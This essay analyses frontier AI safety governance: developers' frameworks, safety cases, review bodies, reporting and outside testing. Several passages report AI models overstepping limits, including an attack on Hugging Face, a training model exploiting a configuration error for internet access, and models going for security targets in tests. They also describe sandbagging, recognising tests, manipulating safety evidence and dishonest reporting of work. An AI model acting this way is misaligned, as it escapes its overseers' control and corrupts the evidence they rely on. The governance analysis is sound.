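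OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Those two flaws were more relevant than the perfect score because the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws.

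Developers have responded to such problems by making their testing rules more flexible. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because its most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped a rule requiring a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, because the science of testing was not mature enough to justify a precise figure. It extended the interval between model reassessments from three months to six after finding that teams were rushing to test often at the expense of quality. These reasons are sensible, but outsiders could have checked a fixed buffer or a three-month deadline more easily than the general requirements that replaced them.

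A more serious problem is that capability tests measure what a model can do, while the risk may depend on what it tends to do. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical, and Fortune reports that this model and an unreleased one were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. At the High level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour only for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's monitoring did not yet cover all training runs and tests in which models could use tools.

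OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI had adequate safeguards but did not apply them to its own research.

OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether the models would attack those instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that avoids traps based on one past incident may still misbehave in a new situation.

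Another incident followed on 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The halt was again prompted by a model's conduct rather than a new finding about its capabilities. OpenAI had promised that month to slow or stop work on "systems we cannot sufficiently safeguard", a broader promise than one triggered by capability thresholds.

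### Safeguards left to judgement

Once a model has crossed a threshold, someone still has to decide how much protection is enough. OpenAI's first framework required models to score no higher than medium after safeguards, which was a fairly clear standard. The 2025 version dropped this method, which OpenAI now calls flawed, and assesses each safeguard separately instead.

The new method is probably better at finding weaknesses, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may score low on a standard test and still help a user who knows how to get around its refusals. But the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is much vaguer than a maximum score.

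Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests on OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, which may still block an answer when the model fails to refuse. Under the framework, OpenAI should set a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but *Path to Astra* does not give that level for refusals, so readers cannot tell whether 91.5% met it.

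*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the website AI Lab Watch's commentary on the 2025 version, made this objection more than a year before Astra. It praised the clearer connection between tests and safeguards, but found that OpenAI generally did not say how much assurance its safeguards had to provide, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It also noted that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. This criticism proved accurate in August 2026, when the company had to develop that response.

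In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework demands, encourages, discourages or allows. They found that it calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of AI risks and allows the chief executive to deploy models with very dangerous capabilities.

Their title is too strong on security, because OpenAI commits to requiring a list of practices for High models, including multi-factor authentication, continuous monitoring and independent security audits. But the criticism is largely correct for misuse and misaligned behaviour. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse, verifying users' identities and having another model supervise its actions, but warns that they are not "a definitive checklist". Its leadership can also accept any remaining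 risk. A customer who knows that a model is High therefore cannot tell from the framework which protections against misuse it will have.

The developers reply that a fixed list could require the wrong protections. OpenAI points out that many of the techniques need more research. Anthropic found lists of controls "overly rigid" when it tried to define the protections for future models, and now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to show. Schuett and colleagues recommended almost the reverse to regulators, which was to start with principles and move towards rules. Moving away from fixed lists can still improve safety if it lets a company replace a weak filter with a better one, but it makes the commitments harder to enforce.

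### The presumption of safety and the move to safety cases

Critics can also object that capability thresholds put the burden of proof in the wrong place. A developer may treat a model as safe until a test shows it is dangerous, whereas the maker of a new aircraft must show it is safe before it carries passengers.

OpenAI's 2025 framework is open to this objection. If a model's scores stay below the chosen levels, the advisory group may conclude that the model has not crossed a threshold and recommend no further action. Yet OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users might get out of a model, because they may later find better tools or methods. It also considers that a model might deliberately do badly on a test, in which case OpenAI would rely on a cautious estimate of the model's real ability.

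Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 partly avoided the problem, because Anthropic had to show that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold. Under such a rule, if a model gets full marks on a test, the company can no longer use that test to show that the model is below a threshold, so it must find other evidence or add safeguards. But the rule still covered only the dangers for which Anthropic had written a threshold.

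A safety case would put more of the burden on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that aviation and nuclear power already use them and argues that they could be used in both company self-regulation and government rules.

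The developer of a model with advanced knowledge of biology, for example, might have to show that the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It could divide this claim into two parts, arguing that people cannot get dangerous help through its products and that they cannot steal the model and remove the filters. It might support the first part with the results of experts' attempts to defeat the filters, and the second with an independent security audit. If a tester later found a reliable jailbreak, everyone could see which part of the argument had failed and whether the conclusion still held.

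Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry now take this form. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet its own recommendation for the threshold on known chemical and biological weapons. It does not commit to following all the recommendations if its competitors ignore them, and in the same rewrite it dropped its earlier promise to pause.

OpenAI adopted safety cases later. In a post of 29 September 2026, quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it called them an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. By 18 November it had introduced them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to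 internal use and then to public release. It cited its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of the model, as an example of waiting until it could meet its safety standards.

*Safety Cases*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases could help companies fulfil the commitments they made in Seoul, but lists open questions about how to construct them. One difficulty is that a model, unlike an aircraft, may recognise a test and behave differently during it. OpenAI recommends measuring how often this happens and blocking progress if it happens too often. Anthropic warns that once models do much of the research behind a safety assessment, they might be able to manipulate the evidence.

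Safety cases also depend on judgement, because people can disagree about whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

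## From ethics boards to named decision-makers

For now, people inside each company judge whether a safety case is strong enough and whether a model may go on sale. Companies had bodies for such decisions before they had capability thresholds. Under the corporate AI principles, these were mostly ethics boards, which advised on or reviewed a company's AI work.

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier ask what such a board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, whether its decisions are binding and what resources it has. The technology companies answered these questions very differently.

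### Review bodies under the AI principles

Google described its internal review process in December 2018, six months after it published its principles. A responsible innovation team first assessed projects, and senior experts from across the company advised on technical questions. A council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. By then, Google had completed more than 100 reviews and decided not to sell a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions.

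Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud division had also turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because reviewers feared the system would reproduce racial and gender biases. Google had blocked new features for reading people's emotions too.

The reviewers evidently had influence, but they did not make the final decision. Google released its Bard chatbot against the advice of staff who had examined it. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that the head of the responsible innovation team had overruled members of her staff who thought Bard was not ready for release. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

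Google's attempt to bring in outsiders ended much sooner. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, including a philosopher, a behavioural economist, a former US deputy secretary of state and the head of a drone company. The council was supposed to meet four times that year and publish a summary of its discussions. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

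The petition was about who should sit on the council. Even with uncontroversial members, the council could only have given advice, and only on questions Google chose to put to it.

Microsoft set up its Aether committee in 2017 to advise senior leaders on AI and ethics. Eric Horvitz, one of its leading members, said in 2018 that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the committee's recommendations. In 2019 the company added an Office of Responsible AI, which writes internal rules and reviews sensitive uses. Staff must report a project if it could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The review often leads to conditions rather than a refusal. For example, Microsoft agreed to sell software that imitates a person's voice, but restricted who could buy it and required the speaker's consent.

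IBM's AI Ethics Board consists of senior staff from across the company. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it declined a client's request for facial recognition to detect fevers and missing masks, according to the same Reuters report. The board concluded that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy.

DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014. Neither company ever named the board's members or published its decisions. DeepMind was more open about its healthcare work, appointing a panel of named independent reviewers in 2016. The panel published two critical annual reports but ended after DeepMind announced in 2018 that its health team would move to Google.

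| Body | Who appointed it | What it saw | Could it stop a product? | Did it publish decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's internal review | Google | Products, research and customer projects | Yes, if the executives agreed | A few examples |
| Google's external council | Google | Nothing, because it never met | No | No |
| Microsoft's Aether committee and sensitive-uses review | Microsoft | Projects that staff reported | Aether only advised, but the company could refuse or restrict a project after review | A few examples |
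| IBM's AI Ethics Board | IBM | Products and client requests that raised concerns | Yes | A few examples |
| DeepMind's ethics board | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |

The published examples came from the companies or from executives talking to journalists. The selection is probably flattering, since companies have little reason to publicise cases where their reviewers were overruled.

### A release decision at Anthropic

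Suppose Anthropic wants to release a model with considerably more knowledge of biology than its predecessor, and tests leave some doubt about whether the existing filters are good enough. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, in-house specialists assess the risk and colleagues look for gaps in their reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. The officer is responsible for carrying out the policy. Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the post in October 2024.

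Both of them have to approve, and Anthropic does not explain what happens if they disagree. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the Risk Report, the internal criticism and the decision promptly afterwards, but neither has to agree before an ordinary release.

Risk Reports appear every three to six months, so many releases will fall between two of them. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant deployment decisions. If Anthropic determines that a model released between reports is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must also publish a separate analysis of its risks.

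The procedure is stricter if Anthropic relies heavily on what it calls marginal risk, for instance by arguing that its model is dangerous but adds little to the danger because competitors already sell similar ones. If this argument "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is a useful check, but the policy leaves judgement calls about its interpretation, including whether the role is major, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be one of the two people making the argument.

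The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its strongest power is to elect some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed it to be able to elect a majority over time. However, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

The Trust gained several more specific powers on 29 April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) record of policy updates. It can request an external review of a Risk Report, it must approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly. Anthropic must also commission an external review if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can establish on its own judgement that important information was left out, as can the board, the chief executive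 and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

These powers make it harder for Anthropic to choose a friendly reviewer, but they do not delay a release. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving it, so the comments could arrive up to 37 days after the directors and trustees got the report. Customers may already be using the biology model by then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later. The Trust can also ask for a private review, so the public might not learn what the reviewers thought.

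### The same decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group weighs test results and safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. It could recommend releasing the biology model, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The leadership appoints members for one-year terms, so it could decline to reappoint someone who kept objecting to launches. It also chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. The group is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

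OpenAI's chief executive can reject the advisory group's advice, and there are practical reasons for this. If the group could block a decision by failing to agree, it might also delay an urgent safety measure, and it would be harder to hold one person responsible for the outcome. But OpenAI does not promise to publish the cases in which the chief executive rejects the group's advice. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, so they can notice a disagreement more easily than outsiders can.

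The group also depends on the people who collect its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains. In May, OpenAI's framework for regulators still listed a Head of Preparedness among those who could propose changes to the framework. A reorganisation can make it harder to tell who is responsible for bringing bad results to the group, even if OpenAI does as much testing as before.

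OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision or order a different course of action, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May, the committee's four leaders included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would have been checking. Altman left the committee within months. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

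It is a little unclear how much power the committee has by itself. O'Brien (2025) writes in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that it can halt releases it finds unsafe. Kolter described a more modest power, telling O'Brien that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request is weaker than a veto, though one from a board committee is hard for a chief executive to ignore, especially if the full board can overrule him.

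The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI. He is not on the for-profit company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano to the committee, giving it a second member with relevant technical expertise. Christiano has evaluated frontier models for the US government and founded the research group from which METR emerged.

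These roles may change as OpenAI rewrites the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI described its new safety reviews in November, it wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. This wording is weaker than the 2025 framework, which treats that step as a normal part of every covered launch.

OpenAI's board has used its power to dismiss the chief executive once, in November 2023, when the directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, he returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. Although the dispute was not about a particular release, a director who considers reversing one will know that employees and investors can make a formally valid decision impossible to sustain.

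### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind is less specific about who decides. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, a model that comes close enough to a capability threshold requires a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve. The framework lists three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It does not identify which of them approved the biology model or who cast the deciding vote.

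Microsoft's framework assigns the final decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which must include an argument that the safeguards have lowered the risk enough and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The framework does not name the officers, but it gives the responsibility to identifiable posts.

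| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with approval from the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | No one named for an ordinary release, though the board oversees management |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | Board of directors |
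| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the response plan | One or more internal councils | No one named |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | No one named, though the board has oversight |

A formal right to approve a release has little effect if colleagues can go ahead without approval. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine containing GPT-4 in India before the board approved it. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

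### How staff can report a breach

Employees are often the only people who can see that a company has skipped a step like this. Suppose an Anthropic engineer discovers that the biology filters have been off for one group of customers for a month. The engineer can raise the problem, anonymously or by name, with the Responsible Scaling Officer or with at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one of the possible recipients must be a board member.

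Anthropic promises to investigate the engineer's report promptly, protect the engineer from retaliation, and correct the problem if the report is substantiated. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about a substantiated breach that poses a material safety risk, and it "may" also tell the public.

Anthropic revised its separate policy on noncompliance reporting in February 2026 and published the revision in March. The new version added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route could matter because much of the Responsible Scaling Policy depends on judgement, so an employee may not be sure whether anyone has broken it.

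Staff also need to know enough to recognise a breach. Anthropic shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and gives the rest of its regular staff a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all regular staff were entitled to the complete report. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth. Those reasons are understandable, but fewer people can now check whether a redaction hides something important.

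Anthropic commits not to use non-disparagement agreements that would stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. The issue became prominent in May 2024, when Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign such agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

Under the Preparedness Framework, any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation through the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating reports and taking proportionate action, but the framework does not require anyone to inform the board. Microsoft staff can raise concerns about its framework through existing channels, including anonymously, with protection from retaliation.

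### The case for internal audit

A reporting channel works only if somebody notices a problem and is willing to report it. Jonas Schuett has argued that frontier AI developers also need an internal audit function, a team that routinely checks whether the company's risk management works. Many large companies have such a team, which is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee.

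Schuett uses a standard model with three lines of responsibility. In the biology example, the first line would be the engineers who build and run the filters. The second would be the risk specialists who set the tests and advise on the results. The third would be internal auditors, who would check the work of the other two. They might find that the engineers had tested an earlier version of the model, or that an unfavourable result had never reached the chief executive. They would report these findings to the directors, who otherwise hear about the company's risks mostly from the managers they are supposed to supervise. Schuett suggests that auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers.

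He concedes that audits slow a company down, that management can capture the auditors, and that auditors are only useful if they are good enough to spot bad practice. The last problem is serious in AI because few people know how to judge a test for dangerous capabilities. But an auditor with no special knowledge of biology could still check whether the right people saw the results before the launch, and that check would have been enough to catch the premature test in India.

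Microsoft's framework is subject to internal audit. Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy. It also commits to a third-party review, roughly once a year, which covers whether the company followed the main procedures but not whether it made good decisions.

Anthropic's first self-review, in October 2024, found mistakes. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety buffer. Anthropic had also replaced some of the autonomy tests specified in its policy without updating the policy, though the text could be read as requiring an update.

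Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and nothing in its account suggests otherwise. By publishing them, it disclosed more than most companies had. But it responded to three of the four by changing or clarifying the policy, including allowing more time between tests. An auditor who reported to the board could have given the directors a separate opinion on whether the company should fix its practice or the policy.

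### Whether named decision-makers are more accountable

Google's 2018 principles did not name anyone who would be accountable for a failure. At Anthropic, journalists, directors and employees would know to question the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive if the company released the biology model with inadequate filters. Those two could not blame a committee, and if they had ignored internal criticism, the board and the Trust would have a copy of it. This arrangement improves on most of the ethics boards.

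But the same officer can propose changes to the policy, interpret it, approve releases under it and receive complaints that the company has broken it. The officer also works for the company, and a co-founder in the post will normally own a substantial share of it. Anthropic has reduced this conflict of interest with alternative reporting channels and a Trust that cannot profit from a launch. OpenAI relies on its board committee for the same purpose. Neither company's framework sets a penalty for the person who makes a bad decision.

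The best test of these structures would be a case in which one of them stopped a release that management wanted, but no such case is public. When O'Brien asked Kolter in 2025 whether his committee had ever halted a release or required changes, Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that has often criticised OpenAI, said the company's new commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, or could be just words on paper.

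OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 comes closest. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and reporting honestly on its work. Jain did not credit the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. Either may have recommended the decision, or management may have reached it alone. There is no sign that anyone overruled the chief executive.

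The older ethics bodies have more refusals on the public record. They turned down lending software, emotion recognition and fever-detecting cameras. Those were mostly individual features or customers, which a company can give up far more easily than its next flagship model. Confidentiality may also help a committee like Kolter's, since managers are likely to speak more frankly to directors who will not repeat what they hear. OpenAI could keep the discussions private and still publish how often its leadership rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice and how often the board reversed a decision.

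## Public reporting and outside review

Technology companies were publishing reports on their own AI work before the first frontier safety framework appeared. These reports have since become longer and more technical, and companies now let outsiders examine some of the evidence behind them.

### Reporting under the AI principles

Google has published a progress report on its AI Principles roughly once a year since 2019. The reports describe staff training, research, new tools and some of the projects that went through review. They give readers a fair idea of how Google organised its reviews. Google wrote the reports and chose the examples itself, so readers can learn that it held back a facial recognition service but not how many risky projects it approved.

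Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that describes a single model's intended uses, training and test data, performance, and what its users should be careful about. The most important demand was that developers report results separately for different groups of people.

Suppose a developer tests software that detects smiles on 900 photographs of younger people and 100 of older people. It makes 18 mistakes on the first group and 20 on the second. The overall error rate is 3.8%, but it is 2% for younger people and 20% for older people. A model card in Mitchell's format would give all three figures. Mitchell and her colleagues accepted that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it.

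*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and co-authors from 30 organisations, recommended that developers make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. For example, "We tested this model for these abilities before release, and here are the logs" is verifiable if somebody outside the company can see the logs, while "We take safety seriously" is not. The paper also recommended third-party audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, a shared record of incidents, and audit trails that let an investigator reconstruct what a developer did. OpenAI staff helped write it, so the company knew of these proposals, but that does not establish where its later rules on outside testing came from.

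### System cards, capability reports and Risk Reports

In its system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that it had taken inspiration from the earlier model card format. A system card typically describes a model and its training in broad terms, reports the developer's tests for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and explains the safeguards. The developer's staff write it and normally publish it on the day the model is released.

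OpenAI's August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models is a typical example. The company reported that neither of the two models in the update had reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and that both had the same safeguards as in the original GPT-5.6 system card. It ran its safety tests, on subjects such as mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting it offers, because most people use the models that way. It ran its capability tests at the highest setting to find the upper limit of what the models could do. The update also included OpenAI's first separate tests of how its models behave with teenagers. System cards therefore cover some harms that the frameworks leave out, although a bad result on those tests does not oblige the company to delay a release.

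The cards are weaker on training data, which developers were meant to describe under Mitchell's format. OpenAI's card for its o3 and o4-mini models mentioned public information, material from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers had provided or generated. Stanford CRFM, a university research centre that grades developers on openness, quoted this passage in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* and gave the company a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquired its data.

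Capability reports and safeguards reports are internal documents. A capability report presents the evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a safeguards report argues that the protections are good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used them to inform release decisions. The public usually gets a summary in the system card.

Anthropic's Risk Reports, introduced in February 2026, have a wider scope. They came about partly because Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, a judgement it called "more subjective than we would like". It therefore promised a separate sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and published one for Opus 4.6 that February.

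A single Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal model that could pose significant additional risks. Under the rules it adopted in February, Anthropic must describe in the report how the models could contribute to a catastrophe, what the tests found, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It must also explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk. The report must record any noteworthy departure from the safeguards described in the previous report and any safety goals Anthropic missed, which system cards don't have to do. If Anthropic had switched off a filter for a month, for example, it should say so in the next Risk Report.

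| Document | Author | Main question | When it must appear | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Developer's staff | What can this model do, and what protects against misuse? | Normally at release | Details the developer considers sensitive |
| Capability or safeguards report | Developer's staff | Has the model crossed a threshold, and are the safeguards adequate? | Before the internal decision | Most of it, apart from a summary |
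| Risk Report | Anthropic's specialists, with comments from internal reviewers | How much risk do all the models pose together, and is it justified? | Every three to six months | Passages withheld for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons |

Anthropic says it will aim to minimise redactions, but its reasons for redacting "include but are not limited to" those in the table, so almost any passage could qualify. Some secrecy is necessary, because a full account of how testers got past a biological filter would help others do the same.

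Companies have published several reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a model card, which was short, until 16 April. It said it had considered the model experimental, although the public could already use it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and told TechCrunch this was because it was not a frontier model. Both companies relied on their own classification of the model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. Lawmakers in California and the EU have since made some of these reports compulsory.

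### Outside testing before a release

All these documents depend on the developer's own account of its evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them, and to protect against blind spots. These assessments have mostly taken place shortly before a release, using access that the developer grants.

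METR had fairly good access, by the standards of the time, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without its usual restrictions, and the raw chain of thought (the text a model produces while working towards an answer). It also answered a questionnaire about risk. But METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post describing the results. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers could not tell whether OpenAI had removed anything.

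Testers also need a developer's cooperation to do this work. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists six evaluation reports from mid-April 2025 to September 2026, five of them produced in partnership with developers. The other covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download many of their models. METR would have needed permission to examine an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic in the same way.

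Time also limits outside review. After testing exposed a weakness in GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix. The UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. That is slightly too strong, because testers hired by a company can still produce good evidence, but nobody independent had verified the version customers received.

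Outside testing can be dangerous because testers sometimes need a version of the model with weaker safeguards to measure what it can do. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its testing partners had found incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. This risk gives developers a legitimate reason to control who gets access to versions with weaker safeguards and where they use them.

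Even a perfect test of the finished model comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do damage inside the company before its release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo, a research organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, wants outsiders to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument about timing seems right.

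### Who chooses, pays and publishes

Under Anthropic's rules, outside reviewers of its Risk Reports must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their managers also may not be relatives or partners of anyone at the company. Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to approval by its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

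Reviewers receive a nearly complete report, with redactions only where the law requires them or where disclosure would endanger Anthropic's legal rights. They comment on the quality of the reasoning and on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They may publish any criticism, including of Anthropic's conduct during the review, as long as they do not reveal confidential information. They have considerably more freedom than METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

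The main limitation is that reviewers assess a report and have no right under the rules to run their own tests or inspect Anthropic's systems. They can ask questions, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering them. If Anthropic's specialists had overlooked a problem, a reviewer might notice a gap in the argument but be unable to find out what was missing. The rules also do not cover payment. Not every report gets a full review. Anthropic must commission one when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, and since April 2026 the Trust can also request one.

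In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It is unclear who would choose or pay the auditors, or whether the public would see their findings.

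OpenAI had already published four areas of work and seven principles for safety assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Security researchers commonly agree to such delays, because an unrepaired flaw is useful to attackers. A delay would be harder to justify if the company released the model in the meantime.

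OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the Accord. OpenAI chose all four organisations, and the terms of the agreements differ greatly.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an outside review. Staff from Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, checking whether the company's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. They will see a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, along with selected tests and many records of earlier training. Transluce accepts no payment,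 but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space.

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides on any request for further access. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the unredacted findings. If Transluce found that an internal-only model deceived its users and that OpenAI's tests had missed it, Transluce could not publish that finding, though the committee would receive it.

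According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo previously worked with OpenAI on training methods meant to prevent such behaviour, so it may be assessing models that its own research helped shape.

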